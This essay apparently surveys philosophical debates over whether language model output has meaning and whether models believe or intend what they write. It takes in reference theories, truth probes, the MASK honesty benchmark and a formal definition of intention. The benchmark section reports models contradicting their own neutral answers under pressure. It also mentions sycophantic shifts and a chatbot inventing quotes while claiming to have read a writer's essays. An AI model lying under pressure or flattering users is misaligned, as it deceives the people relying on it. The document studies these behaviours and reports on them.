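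In *Against Theory* (1982), the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined a case similar to that of text written by a chatbot, in which waves leave a poem by Wordsworth on a beach. They thought that we must either suppose that somebody wrote the poem or admit that the marks only look like words. Michaels has returned to the example many times, according to *What if?*, a response to his work. He was arguing against the idea that a text has a meaning to which critics can choose whether to add the author's intention. For Knapp and Michaels, a text's meaning and its author's intention are the same thing.

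Language models revived the dispute. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued that if one side of a conversation means nothing by its words, the other side's sense of understanding them is an illusion. *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* points out that this is not quite Knapp and Michaels's position, since Bender and her colleagues treat intent as something separate from words that the words need to be grounded in. In 2023 the journal *Critical Inquiry* hosted a forum called "Again Theory" on its blog, and Knapp and Michaels concluded that what ChatGPT produces is not really text.

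Stone and Stojnić think chatbots can write words, but they agree that waves cannot. Waves could leave marks on a beach that have the shape of words without being words, so shape alone is not enough. The example does not show whether the marks lack an intention or a connection to English, because waves have neither. A language model may also lack intentions, but it is connected to English through the large amount of English text it was trained on.

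### Words with a history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models' words do refer to things. They describe a man called Luke who has never heard of the mathematician Peano until he reads a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The article is wrong, because Gödel proved this. If Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano. He can refer to Peano, even though he couldn't recognize him and believes hardly anything true about him, because his use of the name traces back through other people's uses to Peano himself. Mandelkern and Linzen apply the same reasoning to language models, which also get their words from texts in which people used them to refer to things.

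Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept it but deny that a word's history is enough to settle what it refers to. They quote Saul Kripke, one of externalism's founders, who said that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, the name as they use it for the pet doesn't refer to the emperor.

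Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, perhaps no more than a general intention to belong to a linguistic community, and that they know of no clear argument that a model could not have it. A bolder reply is that the aardvark example shows only that an intention can break the chain between a name and its bearer, not that keeping the chain intact takes another intention. Similarly, drivers can leave a motorway on purpose, but they don't have to decide at every exit to stay on it.

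Steffen Koch defends a similar view, on which a model's design keeps the names it writes attached to their bearers, as intentions do for people. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an essay in the journal *nonsite*, objects that training uses people's posts only as data about sequences of words. Someone who counts how often "and" occurs in philosophy books also uses them as data, and the count is the same whether or not Kant meant anything. But counting produces a number rather than another use of the word, whereas a model writes "Peano" because people used that name for Peano. The essay also relies on ChatGPT's account of its own training, which is poor evidence either way.

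Gareth Evans's theory of names distinguishes the producers of a naming practice, who deal directly with the person or thing named, from its consumers, who rely on information that producers pass on. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we can still use it to refer to him. A language model trained on text would be a consumer of every name it uses. This explains why critics feel that something is missing from a model, since it has no direct dealings with anything, but it doesn't imply that the model's words fail to refer. However, Evans thought that a speaker must also show an intention to take part in a particular practice, because many people can share a name. Anyone who drops this condition for language models needs another way to tell the practices apart.

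Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise this objection to Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who have proposed that a name used by a system refers to the main causal source of the information the system received about it in training. For "Muhammad", that might be the boxer Muhammad Ali. A model that told a bank customer called Muhammad his credit score would then be talking about the boxer. The objection is serious if training alone determines what a name refers to, but much less so if the conversation also counts, since the model took this use of the name from the customer's file.

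Ruth Millikan's theory applies to whole sentences as well as names. She thinks words and grammatical forms have lineages, as organs do. People keep reproducing them because they are useful to both speaker and hearer. Statements, for example, have the function of producing true beliefs. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood, and a statement can still have its function even if it deceives everyone or its speaker has nothing in mind. On this theory, the ant's trail has no meaning because its resemblance to English is a coincidence. A model's sentence does seem to belong to the lineage, because how the model reproduces words depends on what people have used them to do.

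It is hard to say how much dependence is enough. A crude program that chooses each word based only on the previous one also reproduces words because of how people have used them, but its output is mostly gibberish. A defender of Millikan can reply that this program captures too little of what the words are for. But a long series of better and better programs lies between it and a modern language model, with no obvious point at which the output becomes meaningful.

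### Designers and photocopiers

The meaning might also come from the people who built the system. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives the example of a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and each get messages from the bank that begin "Message for SAMUEL". Each message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank had either in mind, because the general intentions of the bank, its programmers and its customers are enough to determine whom it refers to. The essay argues that ChatGPT's sentences can likewise be true or false because its designers intended it to produce true and relevant answers. On this view, if a freak accident produced an exact duplicate of the model that nobody had designed or trained, its outputs would be neither true nor false.

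Stone and Stojnić object that the two systems are too different. The bank's programmers decided where in the message the customer's name should go, but no designer decided that ChatGPT should write "that" in a certain reply, or what the word should refer to. Designers' intentions might still make a chatbot's output count as English, which is what Hattiangadi and Schoubye's general argument about conventions was meant to show, but they could not settle which kind of bat a particular sentence is about.

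Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a language model with a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the book means, although the machine has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree about the photocopy, but only because the photocopier preserves the meaning Carson gave her text. A language model writes new sentences, and they doubt that it preserves meaning at all. If a community's language looked exactly like English but every word meant something different, a model trained on that community's writing would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on English, so meaning apparently makes no difference to the model.

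But the photocopier fails this test too. It would make the same marks from a page of the other language, yet we would still say that each copy, including those of Carson, means what its original means in the language it came from. If a machine can pass on meaning while being completely insensitive to it, failing the test doesn't show that a language model can't.

Their concession about copies also implies that the sentences of Block's string-searching machine would be meaningful, because it only repeats lines that its programmers wrote. Oddly, a language model that worked out something new for itself would still produce a meaningless answer.

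### What the octopus lacks

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that nothing could learn meaning from text alone. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes excellent at predicting what each islander will say. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of them itself. It manages small talk well, but when a bear attacks the islander and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus has no idea what to suggest, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything outside the messages.

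The octopus argument has held up poorly as a prediction about language models. The octopus has read only two people's messages, whereas a model's training text includes plenty of advice about bears. The deeper point is about symbol grounding, the problem that the robot reply was meant to solve. Even an octopus that sent excellent advice might have no more idea what its messages were about than the man in Searle's room does.

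That may be true, but Luke doesn't know much about Peano either. If the octopus sent "Climb a tree", the islander who climbed one would have read the message correctly. Bender and Koller's example is good evidence that the octopus doesn't understand its messages, but much weaker evidence that they have no literal meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't rely on this example. They grant that people can refer to Aristotle without having had contact with him, and say that their argument about intentions would hold even if models could do the same.

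Training on pictures as well as text connects the word "bat" with bats through photographs rather than descriptions, which weakens Bender and Koller's argument. It may also weaken Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise, since an internal state that responded both to photographs of the animal and to the matching sense of "bat" would look rather like the concept they say a model lacks. But pictures add little for "Peano" or for words like "although", and they do not give a model any wish to communicate.

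Feedback from people might give a model's internal states content about the world. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière hold that a system's internal states are about the world only if they are causally connected to it and the system has acquired a function that concerns it. Predicting the next token seems to concern only words, but when raters reward true answers, the model may acquire the function of matching the facts. One worry is that raters often reward answers that flatter or merely convince them. Another is that models already wrote fluent, informative text before this comparatively brief stage of training, so it would be strange if the text became meaningful only then. This second worry is a good objection to the idea that feedback gives the model's sentences their meaning, but a weaker one to the idea that feedback gives its internal states content, because a sentence about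 Spain might get its meaning from English before anything in the network is about Spain.

Conceptual role semantics, which Block once defended, tries to manage without such connections for at least some words. It works best for "and". Two rules seem to capture the whole meaning of the word:

- From A and B, infer "A and B".
- From "A and B", infer A, and infer B.

If a model's text reliably follows these rules, then on this theory its "and" means what ours does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic gate follows the same pattern with high and low voltages. They add that the pattern is conjunction only if A and B are claims that can be true or false, and they have already argued that a model's outputs are not such claims.

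Their reply works against someone who tries to give "and" a meaning by itself. Defenders of conceptual role usually hold that a whole network of words and thoughts gets its meaning together, so they will not agree that A and B must have meanings first. The more serious difficulty is that a structure can fit more than one set of things equally well, as in the case of the reflected Othello board. The theory would also establish more than the dispute requires. It is about the concepts a thinker reasons with, so if it applied to a language model, the model would have contents of its own as well as meaningful output.

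### Meaning without a mind

Stone and Stojnić think that these defences mostly concede too much, because the first premise is false even of people. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but a slip of the tongue turns "cats" into "rats". Although she did not intend to say anything about rats, her sentence is about rats, it is false, and she loses the point.

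The example is a problem for Hattiangadi and Schoubye. On their account, the contestant's implicit intention depends on which concept led to her words, and that was her concept of cats. She can't mean cats by "rats", because the word can't mean that in English, and she has no intention about rats. So her sentence should have no literal meaning, yet it plainly has one. They could say that she has a general intention to speak English, and that the rules of English determine what her sentence means. But they argued against Mandelkern and Linzen that a general intention is not enough, because an ambiguous word needs a specific intention to settle which meaning it has.

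Stone and Stojnić also have to explain how Sita's remark can be about the animal when her listeners all think of cricket. They use a standard psychological account of speech production, in which a concept activates an entry in a mental dictionary, along with related entries, and the most active entry controls what the person says. This selection is fast and unconscious, and it sometimes goes wrong. On their view, the most active entry also determines which word the person has uttered. Sita used the word for the animal because its entry was the most active. The contestant wanted "cats" but uttered "rats" because the entry for "rats" was more active.

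Each entry gets its meaning from the word's history. "Racket" in the sporting sense goes back, through French and Latin, to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket" in the sense of noise is a different word that began as an imitation of a sound. A gust of wind that sounds like "Spain" does not select an entry. A language model, however, learns its words from people's uses of them, and its vectors for "racket" differ depending on whether "tennis" or "din" is nearby. Stone and Stojnić take this difference to select the entry.

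Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language also determine what pronouns refer to. One of their examples, from the linguist Andrew Kehler, is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People find this odd and hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, although Thatcher is the only woman mentioned and would make sense. If listeners only looked for what the speaker probably intended, they would have no trouble. They conclude that when two clauses make a parallel comparison, a convention of English matches the object of the second with the object of the first.

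To apply the rule, however, we need to know that the clauses are parallel, and that is not always clear. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", the second clause may draw a parallel, in which case Liz poked Stanley, or it may describe a result, in which case she poked Phil for tickling him. Stone and Stojnić say that the sentence has two underlying forms and that each fixes what the pronoun refers to. But something must determine which form a speaker or a model produced. For a person, the obvious candidate is what the person had in mind, which returns us to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument.

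The processing that produced the words might instead determine who "him" refers to, as the winning entry determines the meaning of "bat". Or the text that follows might determine it, as Eliot Michaelson has proposed for reference in general. If the model goes on to write that Phil apologised for the tickling and rubbed his ribs, we have a reason to think that "him" referred to Phil. Sometimes perhaps nothing determines the referent. The sentence would then be indeterminate in that respect, but it would still mean, in part, that Phil tickled Stanley.

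Stone and Stojnić have a practical reason for wanting model output to be meaningful. They want to be able to call some of it false. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised them, claimed to be reading "every word", and quoted lines she had never written. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, none of this was strictly false, though they can say it was false under the pretence, as it is false in the Sherlock Holmes stories that Holmes lives in Paris. That is coherent, but Guinzburg was not pretending when she complained that the lines were not in her essay.

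### Whether meaningful text is evidence of a mind

The first premise supports two opposite inferences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that a model's text has no meaning because the model lacks suitable attitudes. Someone sure that the text has meaning can infer from the same premise that the model has attitudes. Cappelen and Dever come close to this in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They take a chatbot's apparent use of language at face value and conclude that it knows, believes and wants things. If convention and history are enough for literal meaning, both inferences fail.

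Stone and Stojnić describe three systems that produce the same conversation. In the first, human workers secretly write the replies. The second finds relevant passages in a collection of texts and joins them by simple rules. The third is a language model. The sentences mean the same in all three cases, so we cannot tell from their meaning which of the systems has beliefs or intentions.

Searle and Block can both accept that words can have meaning without a speaker's intention. The man in the Chinese room hands out a slip with a true Chinese sentence on it, though he doesn't know what it says. Giving a system a conscious mind and a purpose would not be enough to make it understand its own text either. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, illustrates this with someone who copies hieroglyphs. The copyist is conscious and is trying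 to get the shapes right, but need not have any thought about what they mean. The copy still records a king's victory if the original inscription did.

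## Whether a model believes what it says

A language model could write "Madrid is the capital of Spain" without believing it, just as a person can copy out a record of a king's victory without believing it. Whether the model believes what it writes depends partly on what a belief is. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) tests language models against two influential accounts of belief, interpretationism and representationalism.

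### Two accounts of belief

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them explains and predicts its behaviour well enough. Its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to succeed. Suppose a user asks a model which city to fly to in order to visit the Spanish parliament, where to send a letter to the Spanish prime minister, and which capital has six letters and fits a crossword. If the model answers "Madrid" each time, we can explain all three answers by saying that it wants to help and believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The explanation needs the desire as well as the belief, because a model that wanted to mislead the user could have the same belief and answer "Seville" to the first question.

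According to representationalism, the model believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain only if it has an internal state that represents this and plays the right causal role. The state would have to help cause the answer "Madrid" and combine with other states, such as one representing that parliaments usually sit in capitals, to produce new conclusions. It might be a lasting feature of the weights or a passing pattern of activations. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, draws the same distinction for people, who believe that Paris is the capital of France even when they are asleep but actively judge that it is only when the matter comes up.

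The two accounts disagree about Block's string-searching machine. It would get the flight, the letter and the crossword right, so an interpretationist must either credit it with the belief or add a condition about how it works inside, as Dennett did. A representationalist can deny that it believes anything, since no state in it functions as a belief about Madrid. Conversely, a representationalist might credit beliefs to a system that contains excellent representations of Spain, while an interpretationist would not if it behaved too erratically for anyone to explain its behaviour by beliefs and desires.

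Grace Helton has argued that someone believes something only if they can give it up when they meet strong evidence against it. This seems to count against language models having beliefs, because their weights don't change during a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still learn from the conversation. If a user pastes in a news report that Spain has moved its capital to Valencia, the model may address the next letter there. So even if Helton is right, a model's temporary states during a conversation could be beliefs, although the lasting states stored in its weights could not.

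### Dennett and Searle on real belief

Daniel Dennett argued that there is no line between really having beliefs and merely behaving as if one had them. His term "intentional stance" refers to predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its moves from its circuits, but it is far easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and then work out what it ought to do. In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail this way has beliefs in the full sense. A thermostat barely qualifies. If engineers kept adding sensors and giving it more to do, we could say more about what it believed, but there would be no point at which its as-if beliefs became real ones.

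Dennett also denied that our own states have a kind of aboutness that machines can only get from us. He described a drinks machine that accepts American quarters until its owners move it to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight. In America, the state it enters when it accepts a coin is about quarters, so accepting the Panamanian coin would be an error. In Panama, the same state is about the local coin, because the owners now use the machine to detect that coin. Dennett thought that natural selection plays the owners' role for people, so our states are about things only in the way the machine's are.

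Searle answered that whether a system has beliefs depends on the system itself, not on how useful somebody finds it to describe the system that way. He wrote in 1980 that the study of the mind takes it as given that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this must be false. He later added that without a distinction between real and apparent mental states, everything would have a mind, since even water running downhill behaves as if it wants to reach the bottom by the easiest route.

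Dennett had a good answer about the water: ascribing a wish to it predicts nothing that we could not predict just as easily from gravity. But the usefulness of such an ascription seems to depend on who is making the prediction. Dennett imagined Martians who could calculate the path of every particle in our bodies and would not need to ascribe beliefs to us. We would still have beliefs. He said the Martians would be missing a real pattern in our behaviour, which exists whether or not anybody uses it.

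That partly meets Searle's demand, because a pattern of this kind belongs to the system and not to its observers. It would not have satisfied Searle, who held that a state has intrinsic intentionality only if it is at least potentially conscious. Anyone who agrees with him about this will find the experiments below irrelevant. Everyone else can ask whether a model's behaviour contains such a pattern, and whether some state inside the model produces it.

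### Four conditions on an internal belief

Researchers cannot measure a model's beliefs as they would measure a person's. To find out whether a woman thinks Madrid or Barcelona more likely to be the capital, an experimenter can offer her a dollar if she bets on the right one. A model cannot collect the dollar, and there is no reason to think it would want it. On the other hand, researchers can read every one of its activations and change any of them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose to look inside for a state that marks sentences as true or false. They set four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

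- **Accuracy.** On questions where the model ought to know the answer, the state should mostly mark truths as true and falsehoods as false.
- **Coherence.** If the state marks "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as true, it should mark "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference.
- **Uniformity.** Researchers should be able to read the state in the same way whether the sentence is about cities, numbers or plants.
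- **Use.** The model should draw on the state, in the way one draws on a belief, when it produces text.

Accuracy is a surprising condition for belief, since people believe many falsehoods. Herrmann and Levinstein include it because we ascribe beliefs to a model to explain why it does so well, and false beliefs would not explain that. They compare this to interpreting a stranger whose language we don't know. We start by assuming that she is right about things like whether it is raining, and only later can we discover that she is wrong about something like monetary policy.

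Uniformity is the easiest condition to doubt. Nobody has shown that the human brain stores beliefs about cities and beliefs about plants in the same format, and we would still ascribe beliefs to people if it didn't. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, meant to ensure that what researchers learn from easy questions will help them read the model's view on hard ones.

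### How a truth probe works

A truth probe uses a model's activations to predict whether the sentence the model is processing is true or false. To train one, researchers feed the model many statements they already know to be true or false and record its activations at a chosen layer, often at the last token. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the invented example below uses only two, *a* and *b*. The first four statements are the training set.

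| Statement | Truth | *a* | *b* | Score | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid is the capital of Spain. | true | 3 | 2 | 11 | true |
| Paris is the capital of France. | true | 5 | 4 | 19 | true |
| Barcelona is the capital of Spain. | false | 0 | 1 | 1 | false |
| Lyon is the capital of France. | false | 2 | 3 | 9 | false |
| Rome is the capital of Italy. | true | 4 | 2 | 14 | true |
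| Milan is the capital of Italy. | false | 1 | 2 | 5 | false |
| Rome is not the capital of Italy. | false | 4 | 1 | 13 | true |
| Milan is not the capital of Italy. | true | 1 | 3 | 6 | false |

One simple method works as follows:

1. Average the activations for the true training statements, which gives (4, 3), and for the false ones, which gives (1, 2).
2. Subtract the second average from the first. The result, (3, 1), is the candidate direction of truth.
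3. Score any statement by how far its activations lie along that direction, which here means calculating 3*a* + *b*.
4. Find the point halfway between the two averages, (2.5, 2.5), which scores 10. Label anything above 10 true and anything below it false.
5. Test the probe on statements that it has not seen.

The probe gets Rome and Milan right, although neither was in its training set, but it gets both negations wrong. It evidently detects whether a sentence mentions a country together with its capital, rather than whether the sentence is true. The two give the same result unless the sentence is negated.

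Real probes have failed in much this way. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were very accurate on their own sets of statements, which contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about as good as guessing, even when the probes had also trained on other negated sentences. Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels by looking for a direction on which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to about 1, but that method proved fragile too.

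Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested whether a model uses the candidate direction, as well as how accurately the direction separates true statements from false ones. They gave a model a statement, asked whether it was true or false, and shifted the model's activations along the direction before it answered. In the invented example, subtracting (3, 1) from the activations for the sentence about Madrid turns (3, 2) into (0, 1), which the probe labels false. If the model then switches its answer from "true" to "false", it was using that direction. Marks and Tegmark reported that such shifts could make models treat true statements as false and false ones as true.

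This is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy, but it comes from a task in which the model classifies statements as true or false. It does not show that the model uses the same direction in other tasks, such as booking a flight. Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction seemed to differ between affirmative and negative statements about cities, which counts against both uniformity and coherence.

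In another kind of experiment, Kevin Meng and colleagues gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it continued with "Paris". They scrambled the activations for the tower's name until the model no longer produced "Paris", then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which brought the answer back. Apart from the activations just before the output, those in a middle layer mattered most. Researchers can then adjust that layer so that the model favours "Rome". Chalmers reports that a model edited this way put the tower in Rome and advised people who wanted to see it to fly there.

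This would not happen in Block's machine, where changing a line affects only the conversation that contains it. But the edited belief, if it is one, is oddly limited. The model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", though anyone who thought the tower was in Rome could have.

### Neutral answers and answers under pressure

A man who tells a tourist that Barcelona is the capital of Spain may know that it is Madrid. To find out, we could ask him again when he has no reason to mislead anyone. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) applies this method to language models with 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them published. Each example pairs a checkable fact, such as whether the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent, with a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. The prompt might ask for a press statement or a grant proposal that would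 read better if the fact were different.

The researchers ask the model the question three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no matters they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. Otherwise they treat the model as having no belief on the subject. A second language model identifies the answer that each reply commits the first model to. The researchers count a reply given under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the belief, and they record evasive replies separately. The examples avoid claims of "new evidence", which might reasonably change a model's belief.

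Grok 2 contradicted its neutral answers in 63 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. Ignorance does not explain these figures. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power gave more accurate neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest under pressure (a correlation of −0.60). When the researchers then removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answer matched the benchmark's verdict 83.6 per cent of the time.

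All of these models date from early 2025 or before. Scores reported in 2026 vary widely. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the programming model it assesses an honesty score of about 45 per cent, and gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 88.3 per cent. Researchers can also change the scores without teaching a model new facts. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), shifting a Llama model's activations raised its score from 53.6 to as much as 81.2 per cent. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), further training halved how often two models contradicted their answers to neutral prompts when given a persona.

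These results show that what a model states under pressure often differs from what it states without pressure, and that the neutral answer is more stable. They don't show that the neutral answer is a belief. Ren and colleagues define it as one, and say they are setting aside the debate over whether models believe things as people do. But a model might only have learned that different texts call for different answers, much as an actor answers differently in character and offstage. One of the benchmark's six kinds of example has no neutral question. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the prompt in that kind of example states the relevant facts privately, and the model is assumed to believe them.

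*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a better test, which compares the neutral answers with what the model does. Suppose a model has to forecast the chance of rain and also decide whether to recommend an umbrella. If its forecast is its real opinion, then among the days when it forecasts a 50 per cent chance, rain should be equally common whether or not it recommended an umbrella. If it rained on 80 per cent of those days when the model recommended an umbrella and on 20 per cent of the others, the recommendation drew on information that the forecast left out, and the model "knows more than it says". An interpretationist should then judge what the model believes by its recommendations rather than its forecasts.

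### The case for belief

Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models clearly represent the world. They argue that models meet the conditions of each of the main theories of representation. Their main example is the Othello network. Researchers could use probes to read the board from its activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, and the network played equally well after an opening move that they had left out of its training.

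Goldstein and Levinstein are less confident about belief, which both representationalists and interpretationists connect with action. A model that only writes has few ways to act, but a person who did everything by typing could surely have beliefs. Models also adapt to other players in games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. An older version of ChatGPT proposed more generous splits if it had already played the other side. Goldstein and Levinstein find such behaviour suggestive but not decisive. They expect representationalists to get an answer sooner than interpretationists, because researchers can examine a model's internal states in full.

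The case for belief is easier to make for a language agent, a program that is built around a language model and stores its memories and plans as sentences, which it consults before acting. David Lewis identified beliefs with whatever states behave as common sense says beliefs do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that engineers design a language agent's stored sentences to behave this way. If "The user lives in Madrid" is in the agent's memory, the agent will look for restaurants in Madrid. Accounts that require a believer to be built more like a human being might still exclude language agents.

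Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think we don't need to look inside a model to tell whether it has beliefs. As Millière and Buckner describe it, their argument starts from the ordinary observation that chatbots answer questions. We are usually right when we say that a person has answered a question, and we say the same of chatbots just as naturally, so we have good initial reason to trust that judgement. Answering requires beliefs and intentions, so if we are justified in saying that a chatbot answered, we are also justified in ascribing beliefs and intentions to it.

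But the inferences in this argument can also be run in reverse. ELIZA also seemed to answer people, and they had good reason to withdraw that description once they learned how it worked. Block's machine would seem to answer everything. So our initial reason to say that a language model answers questions in the full sense holds only until we learn something that undermines it, which might well be something about how the model works inside. Cappelen and Dever are right that a sceptic needs to point to some such discovery.

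Chalmers wants to make the discoveries systematic with a "thought logging" system, which would take the facts about a network's computations, and about its surroundings where they matter, and print out its attitudes as they change. For our exchange, the log might show a goal of naming the capital of Spain, then a judgement that Madrid is the capital, with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.97.

Existing methods give only fragments of such a log. A probe tests for one proposition at a time, and its makers must know in advance which answers are true. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features that people can often interpret, produce an open-ended list. One applied to Claude 3 Sonnet found millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. But if the features for "Madrid" and "capital" are both active, we cannot tell from the list whether the model judges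 that Madrid is the capital, doubts it, or is only considering it.

There is no reliable way to measure how confident a model is in a claim. Millière and Buckner report that Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street object to all three of the usual methods. The first is to ask the model, but its stated confidence is itself randomly generated text. The second is to check how often it gives the same answer, but that depends on settings the user controls, such as the temperature, which don't change the network itself. The third is to use the probability of a token, but this is not the probability of a fact. A model that is nearly certain that Madrid is the capital of Spain may still be as likely to begin its reply with "The" as with "Madrid".

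To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, Chalmers defines attitudes so broadly that even a thermostat has a goal and a representation of the temperature. That is sensible for engineers, but it means a complete thought log could leave Searle's question unanswered, since he never denied that we can usefully describe thermostats this way.

### Wording, and what people say

Small changes in how a user asks a question can change a model's answer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs. It affects both accounts, because an interpretationist needs a stable pattern of behaviour to interpret, and a representationalist needs a state that guides behaviour in the same way across prompts. *BeliefScope* (2026) cites studies in which the phrasing of a prompt or the order of the possible answers changed the results,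 and one in which increasing pressure from a user overturned medical judgements that were initially correct.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation may involve a different agent, such as one that cares about chess or one that cares about poetry, with its own fairly stable beliefs. Whose beliefs these would be is a separate question. Alternatively, the model may have stable beliefs and a stable goal of pleasing the user, so it tells each person what they want to hear.

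The second reply could explain away any inconsistency unless we can find out independently what the model believes. It is plausible when answers shift towards what the user wants, but not when they shift because the options were reordered, since the new answer is no more pleasing to the user. People are inconsistent too, and survey researchers know that the order of questions affects the answers. But rewording a question would hardly ever change the answer of someone who knows the capital of Spain. This suggests that the case for saying a model believes something varies with the subject. Where its answers survive rewording, indirect questions and a little pressure, as they probably do about Madrid, the objection fails. Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed their consistency checks more often.

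Changing an answer is sometimes right. Someone who reads a convincing report that Spain has moved its capital, for example, should stop answering "Madrid" when asked what the capital is. *BeliefScope* aims to distinguish revisions based on evidence from those made under pressure. Many earlier tests did not make this distinction.

A model might also track what people say instead of what is true. Researchers can train truth probes only on well-settled facts, which, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, most Westerners also believe and anyone can check online. A probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting one of these other properties instead. Testing the probe for coherence does not rule this out, because if most people believe a statement, they generally do not believe its negation. Testing it for accuracy rules this out only if the test includes questions that most people get wrong.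 On one such test, TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse than smaller ones because they repeated popular misconceptions more often. Ren and colleagues report that later, still larger models reversed that trend. Those models may track the truth, or only what better-informed people say.

Most of us believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain because people say so, and this is still a belief about Spain. But believing something on other people's word is different from merely knowing that they say it. An anthropologist may know everything a village says about its ghosts without believing in them. She uses that knowledge when she writes about the villagers, but she would still walk through the graveyard at night. We could test a model for the same difference with a case in which nearly everyone is mistaken and the model has seen the evidence that shows it. If we ask what people think, the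 model should give the popular answer, but if we ask it to plan something that will succeed only if that answer is false, its plan should treat the answer as false.

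## Whether a model intends what it writes

A geography teacher who mumbles "Madrid is the capital of Spain" in his sleep believes what he says but does not intend to say it. A language model might likewise have beliefs that shape its sentences but no intention to write them. So we need to know what an intention adds to a belief.

Suppose a woman is walking to the station to catch the 9.15 train to Madrid. She has a reason for going that way, since the train leaves from there. She also has a plan, which guides what she does. Once she had settled on the train, she packed a small bag and stopped comparing air fares. If the road is closed, she will take another one, whereas a suitcase rolling down the same road would stop at the barrier.

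Some accounts of intention start from a person's reason for acting, while others, including Michael Bratman's, start from the person's plan. Stone and Stojnić describe the plan-based accounts as treating an intention as a commitment that limits what a person goes on to consider, even at the risk of missing something better. For example, a woman who plans to drive somewhere may never hear about a cheap flight. If her road is closed, we would expect her to find another on either kind of account, because she still has the same reason and the same plan.

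### A definition with numbers

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, formally define intention in terms of an agent's reasons for acting. An agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In their example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were sure to grow anyway, not watering them would be just as good for her.

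Now suppose that a language model has only two possible replies to the question about Spain: A, "Madrid is the capital of Spain", and B, "I'm not sure". Suppose also that all it wants is for the user to learn the capital. Its utility, a number for how good a result is from its point of view, is 1 if she learns it and 0 if she doesn't. She believes reply A nine times in ten, and learns nothing from B. The expected utility of A is then 0.9 and that of B is 0. The model intends an outcome of A if

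EU(A) ≤ EU(B, with that outcome fixed as A would have left it)

We hold the outcome constant by imagining that she also learns the capital after B, perhaps from a friend, whenever A would have taught it to her.

| Reply | As things are | What she learns is fixed | "Spain" on her screen is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Madrid is the capital of Spain" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B: "I'm not sure" | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

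Fixing what she learns raises B to 0.9, so the model intends to teach her the capital. Reply A also puts the word "Spain" on her screen, but fixing that outcome leaves B at 0, so the word's appearance is only a side effect. The full definition also requires that we fix no unnecessary outcomes. Otherwise the word on the screen would count as intended whenever we fixed it together with what she learns.

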